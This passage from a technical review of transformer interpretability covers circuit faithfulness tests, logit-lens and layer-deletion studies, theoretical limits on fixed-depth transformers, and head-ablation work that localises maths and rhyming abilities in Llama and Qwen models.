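Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's 3.56.

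Completeness requires the circuit and the model to score similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If the model has a second mechanism that the researchers missed, removing the known one will disable the circuit but not the model. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, which is too many to check. The difference was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or entire classes. But when they searched for sets that would make it as large as possible, they found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way, but the sets that showed this mixed heads from different classes, which made them hard to interpret.

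Minimality requires that for each head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads such that removing both v and K gives a clearly different score from removing K alone. Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

Faithfulness was the easiest test to pass. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, differed from the full model by only 0.1, but it failed the completeness test even on random sets and entire classes of heads. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance without including everything the model uses.

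Knowing the connections led Wang and colleagues to predict correctly that if the model depends on detecting repetition, it should make more mistakes when the right name is repeated too. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. A list of labels for individual heads would probably not have suggested this prediction. However, the prediction gave only the direction of the effect, and they concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

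### How much depends on the test

The 87% figure depends on several choices in the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. When they removed individual connections instead of entire heads, the median prompt scored well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position instead of only the positions outside the circuit.

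Scores also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) attribute such extremes to how the score is calculated. It divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts, so a small discrepancy between the two can produce a huge score. This does not explain why the median changes with the method.

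Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Replacing outputs with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit also has to supply it. Neither choice is wrong, but they require different circuits.

Two circuits that score equally well may have little in common. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares automated methods for finding circuits. One method's circuit for indirect object identification was as faithful as the others but contained none of the heads in the standard circuit. The model might have redundant heads, or the faithfulness measure may be too lenient. In a wider comparison of twelve circuits from several model families, patching recovered at least 91% of the behaviour for each circuit. Under a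 stricter test, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuits for Gemma models appeared to fail.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar result for circuits of heads and MLPs in five models. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that two automated methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that the same method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method evidently affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did.

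### From one wording to another

A circuit would be more useful for prediction if it held for every way of phrasing a task. Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits do this by identifying the most important connections separately for each of 1,000 sentences. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They also found different circuits for different templates in indirect object identification and in a number-comparison task. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase it in an unlimited number of ways.

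*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for single prompts and reached a compatible result. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object identification depended heavily on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. Miller and colleagues had already noticed that the circuit from 2022 was more faithful when the sentence began with "John and Mary" than with "Mary and John".

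*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a procedure that can be added to any method of finding circuits and that guarantees a degree of stability when the examples change. In tests on GPT-2 and two kinds of image model, the resulting circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and worked better on unfamiliar data.

The evidence is mixed, however. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* took an agreement circuit found on one template, in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb, and tested it on altered versions of that template. The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on the original and between 81% and 88% on most of the altered versions. The circuit also worked for subjects and verbs that the researchers had held back, but it failed when they inserted an adverb just before the verb.

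These results could both be true in a model with redundant routes. Wu and colleagues tested whether the same connections rank highest on each template, whereas the agreement study tested whether one set of connections is enough on several. For forecasting, it matters more whether a circuit still works on a new wording than whether it ranks first there. But Wu and colleagues also describe a circuit that failed on a new wording. When they patched it from one sentence into another to make a plural verb more likely, the model favoured a singular verb.

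### The same heads in different tasks

If the same heads appear in many circuits, researchers might not have to analyze each new ability from scratch. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites Merullo and colleagues, who found that circuits for different tasks reuse components. Induction heads, for example, help with both simple repetition and indirect object identification.

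Song and colleagues looked for such reuse in tasks with hidden rules. In one, the model had to continue "bear snake fox poppy plate BEAR SNAKE FOX POPPY" with "PLATE". In others, they replaced names or category labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out from the prompt how each symbol was used. They disabled the 50 strongest induction heads in models such as Llama 3 8B and compared the effect with that of disabling 50 random heads. The models depended on the induction heads for the tasks with symbols. Song and colleagues suggest that many previous-token heads and induction heads connect through one shared set of directions in the residual stream, which would let the model combine them flexibly.

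This gives some reason to expect that a model with induction heads will handle unfamiliar symbols, but it doesn't show which rules the model can follow. Completing "PLATE" also requires converting letters to capitals, and a model with an induction head may lack the other parts needed for the task.

Abilities are harder to tell apart by their components when many tasks use the same ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points more with the second method. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shared components were mostly MLPs, and the few shared heads had general roles. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to a task but varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in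 at least half the examples typically made up 3.9% of an example's circuit, while heads and MLPs that recurred that often made up 88.6%.

The same heads can exchange different information in different languages. Franco and colleagues examined indirect object identification in four languages and found many components common to all four. However, the signals between those components, meaning the directions in the residual stream that affected a head's attention, were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

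### Counting the connections

A complete list of head roles would therefore still need a description of the connections, and there are far more possible connections than heads. In a model with L layers of H heads, a chain of k heads can use any k layers and any head in each. The number of such chains is

(number of ways to choose k layers from L) × Hᵏ

| Model | Heads | Chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of four |
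|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 9,504 | 380,160 | 10.3 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 507,904 | 163 million | 37.7 billion |

Llama 3.1 8B has about seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small, but more than 3,600 times as many possible chains of four heads in which each head is in a later layer than the one before. Within a chain, each head's output can feed into the next head's queries, keys or values, and the MLPs between the heads add further routes.

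The model uses only a small fraction of these on any one prompt. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the traces by Franco and colleagues contained 85 components and 154 connections on average, which is few enough to examine. But someone has to run the model on a prompt to get its trace, and another prompt may give a different one. Doing this for many prompts and tasks also takes a lot of computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that extracting 75 circuits, for two simple tasks in a single family of models, took about 736 GPU-hours.

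## What layers contribute and what depth rules out

Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers but billions of possible chains of heads, so layers are much easier to study one by one. The number of layers is also one of the few facts known about a model before training, and some tasks provably need more layers than others.

### Reading a prediction off each layer

The logit lens takes the model's last step, the conversion of the final vector into token scores, and applies it to the vector that leaves an earlier layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. In the form that Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) give in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, the prediction at layer l is

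pₗ = softmax(W_U norm(xₗ))

where xₗ is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The lens sets everything that later layers add to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. An early layer may hold useful information in a form that W_U doesn't pick up. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), compensates by training a small correction for each layer.

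A model can reach the correct answer at an intermediate layer and still give a wrong one at the end. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to models completing stories about families. A story might mention that Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, the lens gave family words a very high probability at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and in almost all of them that probability dipped in the final layers. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, was the most extreme case. On stories with ten family links, its top word was correct up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last one. Curth and colleagues suspect this was partly because the prompts did not follow the format the model was trained on.

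### Deleting and swapping layers

When a layer is deleted from a transformer, the residual stream still carries the output of earlier layers to the next one, whereas in a network without a residual stream, the deletion would cut off everything before it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, for example running layer 6 before layer 5. They then measured how much the output probabilities changed, how often the most probable token stayed the same and how well the models did on three benchmarks.

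Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. In some models, swapping the last two layers was just as harmful. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, so the exact order of some layers apparently doesn't matter much. Belrose and colleagues had already deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial.

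Lad and colleagues suggest that training builds many overlapping routes to the same prediction, so a model can lose one of them. In a harsher test, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed three consecutive layers at a time from the 24-layer Pythia-410M. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 34.7 to 84 without layers 10 to 12, and to 2,130 without layers 5 to 7.

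Lad and colleagues used these and other measurements on 16 models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to propose that every prediction goes through four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Join the tokens of a word or name | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one in Pythia 2.8B collects the pieces of long words |
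| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Work out meaning in context | A simple classifier distinguishes a river bank from a robbed bank best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling (from the middle on) | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Predictions through the logit lens become more certain, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Eliminate weak candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

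They also made models run a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain than usual, which fits the last two stages. The boundaries between stages are approximate, several stages may overlap in one layer, and individual tokens may take different paths.

The stages describe how a model arrives at any next token. Weak and strong models both go through them, so they don't help much in predicting what a particular model can do. The proportion of promoting and suppressing neurons in each layer did vary with model quality, and was five to eight times higher in the best Phi models than in GPT-2. This comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in their training data.

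### Whether later layers compute anything new

If each layer built on the results of the one before, a deeper model could do longer calculations. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether layers do this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten maths problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Those contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though skipping a later layer affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The later layers therefore do useful work, but mostly independently of one another.

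A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only for the first part of the text and measured the effect on the rest. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had little effect, except for a few at the very top. The second half seems to refine the probabilities for the current token and produce little that later tokens use.

They also checked whether harder problems made the model rely on later layers. For this they used the average layer number, weighted by importance:

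depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l), with both sums running over all layers l

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, nor with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers.

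Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). Models of different sizes effectively used about the same share of their layers across tasks, and further training on a reasoning model's output did not noticeably raise that share. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of protein sequences, where skipping later layers usually had only a minor effect on the layers after them.

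Curth and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that earlier studies defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens, whereas their own family stories have one-word answers and a known number of links. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed correct answers to short stories several layers earlier than correct answers to long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after the researchers retrained all their weights on the stories, but those models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in the training set. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on maths processed later steps in deeper layers. How a model uses its depth therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture.

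Kim and Lim measured directly how much layers depend on each other. Suppose layer i adds g_i(x) to the stream and layer j comes after it. The part of layer j's output that exists only because layer i ran first is

U = g_j(x + g_i(x)) − g_j(x)

If layer j would have written the same thing anyway, U is zero. For a longer run of layers, the joint part is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller groups could account for. In Pythia 6.9B, the joint part for six neighbouring layers grew during training from 0.02 to 1.40 times the size of what the last of the six writes. This ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part is not a share of that output. Removing the joint part for three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector of the same size doubled it. In Amber 7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

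These results conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they seem to. Kim and Lim found the strongest joint computation in a band of fairly early layers in Pythia-410M, the model they show in detail, and Csordás and colleagues also found most of the dependence in the first half of the layers. However, Kim and Lim tested only groups of up to six neighbouring layers, so they did not measure interactions between distant layers, which occur in many circuits.

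The number of layers is somewhat useful for making rough forecasts. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally scored higher among 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for other aspects of size. But if a deeper model mainly performs the same computation in smaller steps, we can't infer any particular new ability from its extra layers.

### What suffers when layers go

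Removing layers harms maths more than most tasks. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers. This damaged the model's maths but had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes the same contrast in earlier work. Models that lost 20% to 25% of their layers could keep over 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks, but did so less consistently on GSM8K, where they have to write out solutions to maths problems.

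Csordás and colleagues did not find deeper computation on harder problems, which does not fit well with the common explanation that the deeper layers are important for reasoning. Length may also play a part, because a multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a written solution takes many, and a mistake can occur at any of them. If a damaged model made its original choice at 95% of positions, independently each time, it would reproduce a 150-token sonnet exactly about once in 2,200 attempts. Many of the changes would be harmless, but a different word at the end of a line could spoil the rhyme. The benchmarks Lad and colleagues used do not include verse, so the size of this effect is a guess.

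A layer's heads and MLP serve different tasks, so a layer is not a maths module even if removing it causes a large drop in maths performance. A single task can also depend on several layers, as the circuit for indirect object identification does. The same computation can take a different number of layers in another model, so layer 12 in one model may not do the same thing as layer 12 in another.

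### What one layer cannot do

Knowing how many layers a model has can still rule things out. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that if a one-layer transformer solves the induction task (predicting whatever followed the current token last time) for every text of n tokens, then

h × m × p ≥ c × n

where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors, p is the number of bits used for each number, and c is a positive constant. This holds even with a vocabulary of three tokens. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, and p only has to grow like the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

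The proof involves two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which, and she can send him only one message. The message has to be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them when he wanted a bit where they differ.

Now the two write a text together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 in his other positions, and the text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the text is

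0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

A model that solves the induction task must output 1 at the end, because 1 followed the earlier "?". Bob needs information from Alice to run the model, but she doesn't have to send all her tokens. Each head's output is a weighted average, and the query at the end always comes from "?", so Alice can calculate her tokens' part of the average without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she sends that partial average and the logarithm of its total weight, and Bob adds in his own tokens. The message takes about h × m × p bits. It must contain at least k bits, and n is 2k + 1, so the size of the layer must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

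With a second layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's tokens, so she can no longer prepare her part alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that no comparably short exchange could work for all two-layer transformers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves limits for deeper models by using a more elaborate form of communication and a task that applies several functions in sequence.

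At realistic sizes, the one-layer theorem rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A Llama 3.1 8B layer has 32 heads and 4,096-number vectors, so at 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 2.1 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a layer doing induction on texts of many thousands of tokens. Difficulty in training may limit one-layer models more than the theorem does. Sanford and colleagues mention that Bietti and colleagues successfully trained two-layer models on a version of the task but found this difficult with one layer.

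Similar proofs cover other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a small one-layer transformer can't check whether brackets of several kinds are correctly nested. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a limit for function composition, looking up one fact and using the result to look up another. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a proof that two narrow heads can solve tasks that a single head can't, however wide it is.

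### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

A longer text gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as long as the number of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

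TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, including some that check whether most of their inputs are 1. A circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, within limits, but the number of steps from input to output must stay fixed. These circuits can count, sort and multiply whole numbers, but they probably can't keep track of a long series of changes. Suppose five objects stand in a row and each token is an instruction to rearrange them. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that working out the final order is outside TC⁰. If they are right, every fixed-depth transformer fails on some list of instructions once the lists are long enough.

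The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that each doubling of the list requires only a few more layers. Eight rearrangements can be combined in pairs to make four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. They proved that

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

are enough for lists of n instructions, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same formula covers any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could do in one reading. It allows 64 tokens with 32 layers and about 262,000 with 80. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

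They also showed that 32 layers can determine whether a route connects two points in a network of 128 points. But their construction uses 128³ blank tokens, about two million, as working space, and some of its heads can attend to later tokens, which heads in ordinary language models cannot do.

Extra width is a very inefficient substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as any fixed power of the text's length.

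### What writing out the steps changes

All these limits apply to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its intermediate steps gets a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In the rearrangement task, it could write the current order after each instruction. Working out each new order would then take only one rearrangement, however long the list of instructions was.

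The model has to write enough steps, though. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model can still solve only problems in TC⁰. Csordás and colleagues point out other drawbacks of writing out steps. Intermediate results have to pass through discrete tokens. People also rarely write out small steps such as individual arithmetic operations, so a model may not learn from its training texts when it needs them. Still, the number of layers is a much weaker guide to what a model can't do if the model can write at length before answering.

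### From a possible ability to an actual one

An impossibility theorem covers every setting of the weights, so it applies to any trained model that meets its conditions. But it proves only that the model gets at least one input wrong, and the model may be right on nearly all the inputs it receives. A construction like the one for rearrangements shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Pythia 6.9B outputs noise before training, even though it has the same heads and layers as the trained model.

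In one experiment, what was possible and what models learned were quite close. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements. For each model, they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate. The best results for each depth fitted the line

layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, a 6-layer model has a range of about 23 tokens and a 24-layer model about 310. Doubling the 6-layer model's width added only about seven tokens. The number of layers is a good predictor of these models' range only because the researchers trained them all on exactly this task. A general language model learns from whatever its training text contains, so two models with the same number of layers may have learned quite different things.

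The limits on depth do not rule out writing a sonnet, which is short and requires only small counts. Rhyming may well take more than one layer. Heads can't attend to later tokens, so when the model processes the last word of a line, it has no information about the line break that follows. The obvious solution is for one head to copy the word to the line break and for a head in a later layer to attend to line breaks. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so both have enough layers for this, and we can't use the theorem to predict which of them writes better sonnets.

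A sestina comes closer to the limits. The same six words end the lines of every stanza, and a fixed rule reorders them from 1 2 3 4 5 6 to 6 1 5 2 4 3 each time. After six changes the original order returns, so a model could find the order for any stanza by counting. Suppose a poet prescribed a different rearrangement for each stanza and asked the model to write the last stanza first. With enough stanzas, this would be at least as hard as the task with five objects, and probably beyond any fixed-depth transformer in a single pass. A model that writes the poem from the beginning has to make only one rearrangement per stanza, because the previous stanza is already in the text.

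## Which abilities fail when heads are removed

Removing a few heads directly tests whether an ability depends on particular parts of a model. It is more precise than removing a layer, which takes out all the layer's heads and its MLP. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each of maths, coding, swearing and rhyming, they searched for the five heads whose removal lowered performance most. The largest effect on maths was in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 784 heads. Zeroing five of them cut its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 82.6% to 22.1%, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 percentage point.

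### Finding five heads among hundreds

The obvious way to find such heads is to remove each one in turn and measure the accuracy, which takes 1,024 evaluations for Llama 3.1 8B. A more thorough "greedy" search removes the most important head, tests all the others again without it, and repeats this until it has removed five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues usually needed only 100 or 200. They removed a different random set of many heads each time, then worked out which heads accounted for the drops in accuracy.

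They model the accuracy in run i as

yᵢ = β₀ + Σ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ + εᵢ, with the sum running over every head j

where β₀ is the accuracy with all heads in place, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i removes head j and 0 otherwise, xⱼ is the change that removing head j causes, and εᵢ is whatever the rest of the equation misses. There are far more heads than runs, so many sets of values for x fit the results equally well. A method called Lasso regression chooses the values that minimise

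(1/2M) Σ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs and λ, here 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. The first part penalises a poor fit to the measured accuracies. The second penalises every head that has an effect, which favours explanations that involve few heads. The five heads with the most negative values go on the list.

A toy example shows why the penalty helps. A model with six heads is 80% accurate, and each of four runs removes three of those heads.

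| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

Perhaps removing B costs 30 points and the other heads make no difference. But the results also fit if removing A, C, D or F costs 15 points each and removing E adds 30. The sizes of the effects add up to 30 in the explanation with B alone and to 90 in the other, so Lasso picks B. (The penalty also shrinks the estimate very slightly, from 30 points to 29.98.)

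The method assumes that only a few heads matter for a task and that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. It treats any interaction between heads as part of the noise term ε. The estimates also rest on little data per head. For GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 100 runs removed about 2% of the heads, so each head was missing from only about two runs.

### What the models lost

The table gives accuracy before removal (per cent) and the average drop over three random seeds (percentage points). The maths and rhyming columns come from separate experiments, each of which removed its own set of five heads.

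| Model | GSM8K before | Drop | Rhyming before | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 67.3 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 65.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 38.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 30.1 |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by about 6 points on GSM8K and by less than 3 on each of the other benchmarks, so it matters which heads are removed.

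The evidence is strongest for maths. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a benchmark of bare sums, by 60.2 points. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, together account for most of the loss on GSM8K (35 points). Nikankin and colleagues had already identified these two heads by studying how the model calculates, and found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second. Bair and colleagues' search found the same heads using only accuracy scores.

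The figures only partly support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise their abilities more strongly. Llama 3.2 1B lost fewer points on GSM8K than the two larger Llama models, but it started with a lower score and lost a larger share of it than the 8B model did (69% compared with 52%). The drop in rhyming got smaller as the Llama models got larger, and the largest Qwen model lost the least on maths.

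The small losses on general benchmarks may also understate the damage. All four benchmarks ask the model to choose among given answers, so they would not reveal damage to writing in general. This matters less for maths, because Arithmetic doesn't require a written solution either. An average can also hide a large loss on one benchmark. Without its five rhyming heads, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 3.6 points on average, mostly because its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell from 80.4% to 70.5%.

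### The rhyming heads

To test rhyming, Bair and colleagues compiled a set of words with easy and difficult rhymes, partly by hand and partly with AI, and used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary to recognise correct rhymes automatically. Each of the 113 prompts is worth 0.9 points. They used a random 50 prompts to identify the heads whose removal damaged rhyming, then calculated the final scores on all 113. Because nearly half of the test prompts had also been used to select the heads, the drops are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new words.

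The published lists of heads for Llama 3.1 8B come from four search methods, and only L0H29 is on all four. Removing just the first head on the main method's list, apparently L0H29, lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, about as much as removing five heads did on average in the table above. The other four heads varied with the method and may often have contributed little, although removing one set of five lowered accuracy by 34.5 points.

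L0H29 is in the first layer, so it receives only token embeddings. It might do a preliminary step, such as joining the pieces of a word, but Bair and colleagues did not study how it works. The model can't depend entirely on L0H29 to rhyme, because it still got almost half of the prompts right without it. The test covers rhymes for individual words, a much smaller task than choosing line endings in a poem (a later section describes how a model plans those).

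Some "rhyming heads" are also on the lists for other abilities. In Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H25 is on the lists for both rhyming and maths, and in Llama 3.1 8B, L14H12 is on the lists for both rhyming and swearing.

### Universal heads and multiple-choice heads

Some heads affected so many tasks that Bair and colleagues called them universal heads. They are all in the first two layers, mostly among each layer's last few heads. Without head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 78.5% to 1.2% on GSM8K and to zero on Arithmetic and both coding benchmarks. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on one coding benchmark it wrote a function for finding prime numbers whatever the question was. Rhyming hardly changed, so these heads are not quite universal.

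Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads from the lists for individual abilities. This is sensible if the aim is to find specialised heads, but it is also part of the reason the losses on general benchmarks are small.

In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the head L0H22 lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to roughly the level of guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed too, while most other tasks were unaffected. The head evidently had more to do with the format of the questions than with their subject, so testing only WMDP could have led someone to conclude wrongly that it held dangerous knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, no set of heads had a large effect on WMDP, and removing the five listed for biology lowered accuracy on the biology questions by only half a point.

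### How far the lists agree

Bair and colleagues compared their method's top heads for GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B with those found by the one-at-a-time search, which they used as the standard. With 100 runs, their method found on average half of the search's top two heads and a third of its top five. With 300 runs, it found 67% and 53%. They attribute the low agreement to the fact that only two heads matter much, while the other three in a top five have small effects and are hard to rank.

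The published lists fit this explanation. All four search methods found L16H21 and L15H13 for maths, L24H31 for coding and L11H2 for swearing, but they agreed on little else. We can therefore have some confidence in one or two heads per ability, but not in a set of five.

### Needed, but not enough

Bair and colleagues stress that their heads are "necessary, but not sufficient". In experiments they describe as preliminary and give no figures for, the model did poorly when they kept only the heads for a task and removed most of the others. In the lay summary of *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, they write that just five heads "can be responsible for" a model's ability to do maths, which a reader could easily take to mean that those heads do the maths. Even "necessary" is a little strong, since Llama 3.1 8B still solved more than a third of the GSM8K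 problems without the five heads.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, come closer to asking which heads would be enough. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together while the model's own weights stay fixed. The gates G minimise

−Σ log p(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

where x is a prompt, y is the correct text and σ⁻¹(g) = log(g / (1 − g)), with a limit on how large it can get. The first part rewards good predictions. The second gently pushes every gate towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign and compare the results.

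| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Worse performance |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models on three kinds of task. On maths, 52.6% of heads were facilitating, compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on common-sense questions. When they repeated the fit ten times on the same model, a head's role often changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one fit, but only 1.4% were in all ten. For maths, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that could each support a task, and that what a head contributes depends on which others are active.

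For maths, 25.3% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B amounts to about 259, whereas Bair and colleagues list five. The two studies used different maths problems, and Bair and colleagues used a version of the model further trained to follow instructions. But the counts probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. A head can be worth keeping in every fit even if removing it barely affects performance, and only a few heads are so important that the model fails badly without them.

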